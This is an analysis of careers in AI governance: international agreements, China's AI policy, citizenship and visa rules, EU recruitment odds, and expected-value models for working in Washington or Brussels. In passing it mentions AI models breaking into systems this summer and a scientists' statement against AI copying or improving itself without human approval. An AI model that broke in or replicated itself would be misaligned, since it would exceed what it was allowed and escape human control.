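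Congress has limited power to bring about an international agreement, because the president conducts American diplomacy. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, the same share needed to override a veto. But Congress could pass a domestic law with testing rules close to Europe's, and the US and EU could then recognise each other's tests without a treaty. An EU official who wants an agreement before 2029 might therefore achieve more by helping congressional staff with definitions than by drafting a pact for Trump to sign.

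At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to agree by the following year on a framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The UN has the widest membership of these forums, including China, but having so many members also makes it harder to agree on a demanding text.

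### China as a separate case

China is the second AI power, so work on Chinese policy has a different purpose from work in a middle power. China's government has direct authority over developers that Washington and Brussels can influence only from outside. Chinese companies and officials decide whether to release a model at all, which is the most important decision because many of these developers release open-weight models. If a researcher persuaded one leading developer to test before each release whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, every country where people download its models would benefit.

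China's choices also affect which AI policies are politically possible in the United States. The objection that safety rules would let China pull ahead would be weaker if Chinese developers faced similar rules and outsiders could confirm this. Chinese officials have the same worry about the United States, so credible information about each side's rules could help people in both countries who favour caution.

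*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a series of international proposals from China, including a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan to help other countries build AI capacity in 2024, and an action plan in 2025. China promises developing countries "inclusive" AI and supports frameworks led by the UN. Wong and Fedasiuk think China wants goodwill, and standards that make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to compete.

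They also argue that Chinese rules treat safety mainly as protecting the regime. A safety benchmark from a government think tank, for instance, tests how models handle "sensitive politics" such as territorial claims. An agreement that used the word "safety" without defining it could let Beijing count censorship as compliance.

Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that the United States should take part in international talks even if much of China's engagement is for show. Their main concern is American competitiveness rather than reducing catastrophic risk. A standard that helped Chinese exporters could still make the world safer if it required serious testing.

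Unlike US federal law, China's domestic system requires developers to register certain AI services and have them reviewed before offering them to the public. The reviews deal heavily with political content, but the government could add tests for dangerous capabilities without creating a new approval system. Someone who can read the technical rules in Chinese could tell foreign governments whether it has added such tests.

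Official talks between the great powers have produced little lately. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November but, in Rachman's judgement, agreed nothing significant. Carney and Xi had met two days earlier and agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian summary included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Carney also proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, and told the Asia-Pacific summit that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)).

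Unofficial dialogues bring together academics, company researchers and former officials, who can explore ideas without committing their governments. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. The statement gave the two sides a common list of dangers but did not require companies to test for them.

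The best official result is a narrower one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial groups had discussed military AI for years before, but largely in private, and nobody has shown how much they contributed. Such dialogues may also influence legislators directly. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on Capitol Hill where two Chinese experts spoke by video.

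80,000 Hours sensibly has a separate career review for AI safety and governance work related to China, since the skills are so different. The work suits people who read Chinese well, understand how the party and the state make decisions, and know enough about AI to notice when a translated term is misleading. It also takes patience, since a useful relationship with a Chinese laboratory may take years to build. Chinese nationals and people who have lived in China have a clear advantage. Others could need several years to learn these skills.

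Working with China on AI governance also carries unusual risks. Technical advice meant to make models safer could also make them more capable, or make a censorship system work better. A foreign expert's presence can lend credibility to a Chinese initiative with little substance. Chinese participants may attract suspicion at home for working closely with foreigners, and they would suffer more than their Western colleagues if a dialogue went wrong. Long stays in China and close contacts there can complicate Americans' security clearances, so anyone hoping to work in US national security should think about this early.

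### What an agreement could do without the United States

An agreement among middle powers could bind American companies through its members' laws, but mainly if those companies want to sell in member countries. Britain could also regulate how Google DeepMind uses its models internally. Until the United States joined, the members would have little control over other American companies' unreleased models, or over a company that stopped selling its best models abroad.

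Suppose that a year's work on the Technology Stability Board does 1 unit of good if the United States stays out and 10 units if it joins. If *p* is the probability that it joins:

*expected value = 1 + 9p*

If the United States has a 10% chance of joining, the work is worth 1.9 units, and slightly more than half of that comes from the case in which it joins. At 50%, the work is worth 5.5 units. These figures are invented, but they show why someone can reasonably work on the board while expecting the United States to stay out. They also show how much the value of a job in Ottawa can depend on American politics, and therefore on people working in Washington.

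Other countries may have to start work on an international agreement long before the United States is interested. Chatham House (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. It notes that the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety norms and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Governments set up the FSB within months of the worst of that crisis, partly because they could expand the Financial Stability Forum, which had existed since 1999.

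A list of crises that produced agreements leaves out the crises that didn't. Governments have so far responded to this summer's break-ins by AI models with speeches, summits and requests for information. A larger disaster might prompt stronger action, but it could also lead the United States to restrict its models without negotiating with other countries. Preparing for a crisis is useful only if the first serious one leaves time to respond.

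A Canadian official who joins the effort now could work on the board's legal charter or on a common format for reporting AI incidents. The charter will matter only if enough governments sign it. Britain and Canada could start using the reporting format on their own, and an American agency could adopt it later without the president having to agree to a new institution.

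## Who can get which job, and how much difference would they make?

Most government posts are open only to citizens, so citizenship often determines which government a person can work for, regardless of the stakes or how much influence they would have. Think tanks are much more flexible about nationality.

### Citizenship rules

Most US federal agencies can't hire most non-citizens, because Congress forbids them to spend its money on paying them. The Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment* lists exceptions, including green card holders (permanent residents) who are seeking citizenship, some refugees, temporary translators, and people hired for up to 60 days in an emergency. Executive agencies still rarely employ green card holders, so that exception matters mainly for jobs in Congress. Even there, 80,000 Hours warns that staff jobs are harder to get without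 citizenship.

Many national security posts also require a security clearance, which only citizens can get. The background investigation can take many months, and current drug use, including marijuana use in states that allow it, generally disqualifies an applicant. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, an anonymous post from around 2020, lists other possible problems, such as contacts in Russia or China, a second nationality, and past work for another government. The last could affect a European who plans to start at the Commission and move to Washington later.

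Think tanks can hire people whom government agencies can't. In July 2025, Wildeford listed openings for non-Americans at RAND and at the Center for a New American Security in Washington. RAND was hiring in the United States and Europe, and the Center offered three-year posts and help with relocation. Wildeford's own think tank, IAPS, offered help with visas.

The European Commission employs only citizens of the 27 EU member states. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a working knowledge of a second. An American with a grandparent born in Ireland can usually become eligible to apply by claiming Irish citizenship.

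EU citizens can also work on AI policy outside the Commission. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024) suggests the national authorities that enforce parts of the AI Act, the Dutch officials who handle export licences for ASML, and the offices of members of the European Parliament.

Britain's nationality rules vary by job. According to the anonymous post from 2020, the intelligence services, the diplomatic service and some other employers take only British nationals, while much of the civil service is open to other Europeans. EU citizens could still move to Britain freely then, but most now need a visa. UK AISI also restricts some jobs to British nationals, including one it advertised in 2025 for an analyst to help the government prepare for transformative AI.

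### How a foreigner can reach a federal job

A foreigner who wants to work in the US government usually passes through several kinds of immigration status, each of which opens more jobs than the last:

| Status | Policy work it allows | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Student visa | Research on campus and some internships | The degree, plus one to three years of work afterwards |
| Temporary work visa (such as an H-1B) | Think tanks, universities, companies | Three years, extendable to six for an H-1B |
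| Green card | Also some congressional jobs | Permanent; the holder can apply for citizenship after five years, or three if married to a US citizen |
| Citizenship | Everything, subject to a clearance | Permanent |

The whole route can take more than ten years, and some people never get the green card. The 2020 post estimated six to ten years for a European. Marrying an American is the quickest way through, since it removes the need for an employer's sponsorship and shortens the wait by two years. People born in any one country can receive at most 7% of most kinds of green card in a year, so those born in India or China can wait decades for one through an employer.

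The route has since become riskier. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people outside the country. A federal court struck down the fee in June 2026, Trump extended it in September, and a second judge blocked it days later. The government has suspended the fee while the cases continue, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. In August the administration also proposed a $103,265 fee on every petition that counts towards the annual H-1B cap.

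Nonprofit research organisations are exempt from that cap, so a think tank that qualifies could avoid both the proposed fee and the lottery for capped visas. However, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* explains that the original $100,000 fee had applied to exempt employers too. According to the Visa Lawyer Blog, a new system weights the lottery by wage, which puts junior researchers on modest salaries at a disadvantage. A foreigner choosing between two think tanks therefore has reason to ask whether each is exempt.

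Starting with an American degree is less attractive than it used to be. In October 2026, the government proposed charging universities $70,000 for each foreign graduate who applies for permission to work after the degree, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *U.S. Immigration Policy & Regulatory Updates* (2026). Few universities would pay that for a master's graduate to spend a year at a think tank. Guidance issued in August lets foreign students do an off-campus internship as part of their course only if every student on the course has to do one. Many policy students used to rely on such internships to make contacts in Washington.

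Green cards have also become less certain. Semafor reported that in May 2026 the government said most applicants would have to apply from abroad, then suggested that H-1B holders would be unaffected. Interviews with 15 immigration lawyers, a federal official and three policy analysts for the Daily Herald's *Trump’s immigration crackdown is keeping foreign professionals out* indicate that the authorities are refusing more work visas and green cards for professionals. The interviews don't show how much a policy researcher's odds have changed.

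A new president could reverse much of this in 2029. Someone who starts now would work under the present rules for the first two years, and nobody can predict the rules for most of the time after that.

### The odds in the EU's entry competition

Most permanent Commission officials are recruited through a competition run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO). Candidates who pass go on a reserve list from which the EU institutions can hire. In February 2026, EPSO opened its first competition for generalist graduates since 2019. The new list has 1,490 places, compared with 147 in 2019.

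*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by officials, encouraged readers to apply. It estimated that an applicant would have about a 5% chance of reaching the list if about 25,000 people entered, as in 2019. If a third of those on the list then got a job, which was a guess, the overall chance would be about one in 60. It also warned that many more people might apply this time.

Many more did. EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) gives the final number of applicants as 174,727, about three times as many as Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), in *EPSO exam*, reported that EPSO was expecting. Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026), in *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job*, expected about 750 people on the list to get permanent posts, or half of them instead of a third. The estimates compare as follows:

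| | Chance of reaching the list | Chance of a job once on it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 competition | 0.65% | High (most seem to have got one) | Up to 0.65% |
| 2026, officials' guess | 5% | One third | 1.7% |
| 2026, actual applicants and the officials' hiring guess | 0.85% | One third | 0.28% |
| 2026, actual applicants and 750 posts | 0.85% | One half | 0.43% |

The overall chance is therefore between one in 350 and one in 230, four to six times lower than the officials suggested. It may also be lower than in 2019, even though the list is now ten times as long.

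These are averages over everyone who applied. When EPSO tried out its testing platform in January, 30% of the people it invited didn't turn up. If the same share miss the real tests, the chance of reaching the list rises to 1.2% for those who take them. Someone who prepares for months and is good at timed reasoning tests could have several times that chance.

Nationality may help some candidates at the hiring stage. Germans made up 6.7% of applicants, while the European Commission (2025) set Germany's "guiding rate", a benchmark for its share of staff, at 13.8%. Italians made up 45% of applicants, against a guiding rate of 11.2%. Under a 2025 decision, the Commission can favour a candidate from an underrepresented country when two candidates are about equally good, but cannot reserve posts by nationality, according to EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition*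 (2026). This could raise a German's chance of getting a job once she is on the list, but it won't help her get onto it.

Applications for this competition closed on 10 March. The reasoning tests began in November, and EPSO (2026) has postponed the remaining tests (EU knowledge, digital skills and essay writing) until 2027. The list will then last only a year. Specialist competitions are more frequent and attract fewer applicants, but most require at least three years of relevant work.

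### Contract posts and traineeships

The generalist competition is also a poor route into AI work. The AI Office has about 140 of the Commission's 32,000 staff, so its proportional share of the 750 new officials would be about three.

The European Commission planned to hire many more people on contracts. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimated about 40 contract posts in 2027 for enforcing the AI Act, if the budget allowed. Contracts start at one year and can run for up to six years in total. The call for applications closed in September, but the Commission keeps the applications in a database and searches it whenever a post becomes vacant. An engineer or competition lawyer has a much better chance of working on frontier AI this way than through an exam open to graduates in any subject, but the contract may end just as they have learned how the institution works.

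Younger people usually get in through traineeships. The officials guess, without much confidence, that over 70% of Commission staff under 30 began on its five-month Blue Book traineeship. Only 10 to 20% of each group of trainees stay on, though the odds are better for people with some work experience or a background in law, economics or a technical subject. A commenter with experience of this path thought the low odds of staying made a traineeship unattractive for anyone past the start of their career.

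The published figures don't show what share of American fellows stay in government, so they can't be compared directly with that 10 to 20%. The Horizon Fellowship's 100% placement rate means that every fellow gets a host office during the fellowship. By that measure, the rate for the Commission's traineeship would also be 100%, since every trainee gets a placement. Wildeford writes that many Horizon alumni move into permanent roles at places such as the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, but he gives no percentage. GovAI's figure of about 60% counts any longer-term job in AI governance, including jobs at think tanks and companies.

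Horizon fellows don't have to be US citizens, so a green card holder can apply years before most agencies would consider hiring them.

### Does having few like-minded colleagues help?

The officials argue that the counterfactual difference is large because few people in Brussels share their priorities. Their best guess is that the EU institutions employ about two dozen effective altruists or people close to the movement, with probably one or two in most of the policy areas they discuss.

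Even if the count is roughly right, it may be a poor measure of how many people worry about frontier AI, since they needn't belong to any movement. The AI Office advertises for specialists in alignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so the runner-up for one of those posts probably cares about AI safety too. For a generalist post elsewhere in the Commission, the runner-up would be very capable, given how many people applied, but probably wouldn't share the successful candidate's priorities.

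In technical posts, a person's counterfactual impact may depend more on scarce skills than on unusual values. The officials say a temporary contract pays about €3,000 to €4,000 a month net, much less than an AI company would pay a good engineer. If the AI Office would otherwise leave a post empty for a year, all the work the new hire does that year is additional.

Officials who prioritise AI safety are rare in Washington as well as Brussels. 80,000 Hours warns that people in the US government will mostly work with colleagues who don't prioritise it, so the counterfactual difference is large there too. This is a good reason to choose a government over an AI safety nonprofit, where the runner-up probably has the same goals. It favours Brussels over Washington only if like-minded people are scarcer in Brussels.

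A newcomer may well make as much difference in Europe as in the US if far fewer like-minded people already work there. The 2020 post ranked US policy careers above European ones, but said the balance might tip if hundreds of effective altruists went into US policy while very few did so in Europe. Suppose each newcomer adds an amount proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of like-minded people already there. If there were 24 in Brussels and 240 in Washington (an invented figure, since nobody seems to have counted), a newcomer would add ten times as much in Brussels for the same stakes. That would cancel out a tenfold advantage in stakes for Washington.

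The formula also assumes that the first person in an institution is the most valuable. That is doubtful in a bureaucracy, where an official needs allies to win an argument. One commenter with long experience of the Commission described cultural friction in some departments that could amount to harassment, and thought hiding one's values was unhealthy and didn't work for long. Converting colleagues also seems hard. Some of the officials had discussed effective altruism with friends at the Commission. Many of the friends were curious, but none changed policy area as a result.

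Suppose one like-minded official in a unit has an impact of 1, two have a combined impact of 4 because they can back each other up, and three have a combined impact of 5. The second person then adds 3, more than the first or the third. If this is realistic, a newcomer would add more by joining a unit with one ally than one with none. Support can also come from outside the office. Another commenter, who has organised social events for effective altruists in Brussels since 2016, says hardly any of them worked on EU policy at first, but perhaps half do now.

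### An American and a German choose between Washington and Brussels

Consider an American and a German, both lawyers in their late twenties who know something about AI. Each wants a government post working on frontier AI and is planning for the next 15 years. Every number in this example is an assumption:

- Anyone who is eligible for a government post has a 25% chance of getting one, and needs three years to do so.
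- The German has a 60% chance of getting an American work visa. If she gets it, she has a 50% chance of going on to a green card and citizenship, which takes ten years in all. Her chance of becoming eligible for a federal post is therefore 30%. If she does, her contacts get her into a post at once or not at all.
- Washington has ten times the stakes of Brussels, but one official there has half as much influence. The counterfactual difference is the same in both cities, and expected harm is zero. A year in a Washington post is therefore worth 5 units, and a year in a Brussels post 1 unit.

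| Assumed value | American in Washington | American in Brussels | German in Washington | German in Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming eligible | 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Chance of a post once eligible | 25% | – | 25% | 25% |
| Years in the post | 12 | – | 5 | 12 |
| Value of each year | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Expected impact** | **15** | **0** | **1.9** | **3** |

The American should choose Washington and the German should choose Brussels, although they agree completely about how much each post matters.

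The break-even ratio is how many times more valuable a year in the Washington post must be for the German to do equally well by pursuing it:

*break-even ratio = (0.25 × 12) ÷ (0.30 × 0.25 × 5) = 8*

She believes the true ratio is 5, so she stays in Europe. If she thought it was 10, she would go.

The American can't join the Commission, but she could work for a think tank in Brussels. Suppose she is certain to get such a job and each year in it is worth a fifth of a year in a Commission post. Fifteen years at the think tank would then be worth 3 units, and her break-even ratio would be 1. She should choose Washington unless she thinks a federal post is worth less than a Commission post.

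The German's answer is sensitive to her chance of getting the Brussels post. With everything else unchanged, her break-even ratio is 32 times that chance:

| Chance of a Brussels post | Break-even ratio | Better choice if the true ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.8 | Brussels |
| 25% | 8 | Brussels |
| 16% | 5.1 | Brussels, barely |
| 10% | 3.2 | Washington |
| 0.43% (the 2026 competition alone) | 0.14 | Washington |

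The answer changes just below 16%. A German has a weak case for seeking a job in Brussels if their only plan is the generalist competition, but could have a strong one if they have the skills the AI Office is looking for.

The calculation so far gives no value to the German's ten years of waiting for citizenship. She would probably spend them at a Washington think tank, and might do a lot of good there. Suppose a year at a think tank is worth a fifth of a year in a government post in the same city. Suppose also that she works at a think tank whenever she isn't in government, and returns to one in Brussels if she never gets the work visa, or after six years if she gets no green card. Her expected impact is then about 9.5 units if she tries Washington and 5.4 if she tries Brussels, and the break-even ratio falls from 8 to about 2.3. If the true ratio is 5, Washington is the better choice as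 long as a think-tank year is worth more than about 4% of a government year.

So the case for a European moving to Washington may depend much more on the research she could do soon after arriving than on the federal job she might get a decade later. But some employers would let her do that research from home. If she could work on US policy as effectively from Berlin as from Washington, her expected impact would be about 16.5 units trying for the federal post and 15 trying for the Commission. These figures are close enough that small errors in any of the assumptions could reverse their order.

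If the German starts in January 2027, she will become a citizen in about January 2037. If she expects the most important decisions about AI to come before 2032, she should leave out the federal post and compare a post in Brussels with a think-tank job in Washington.
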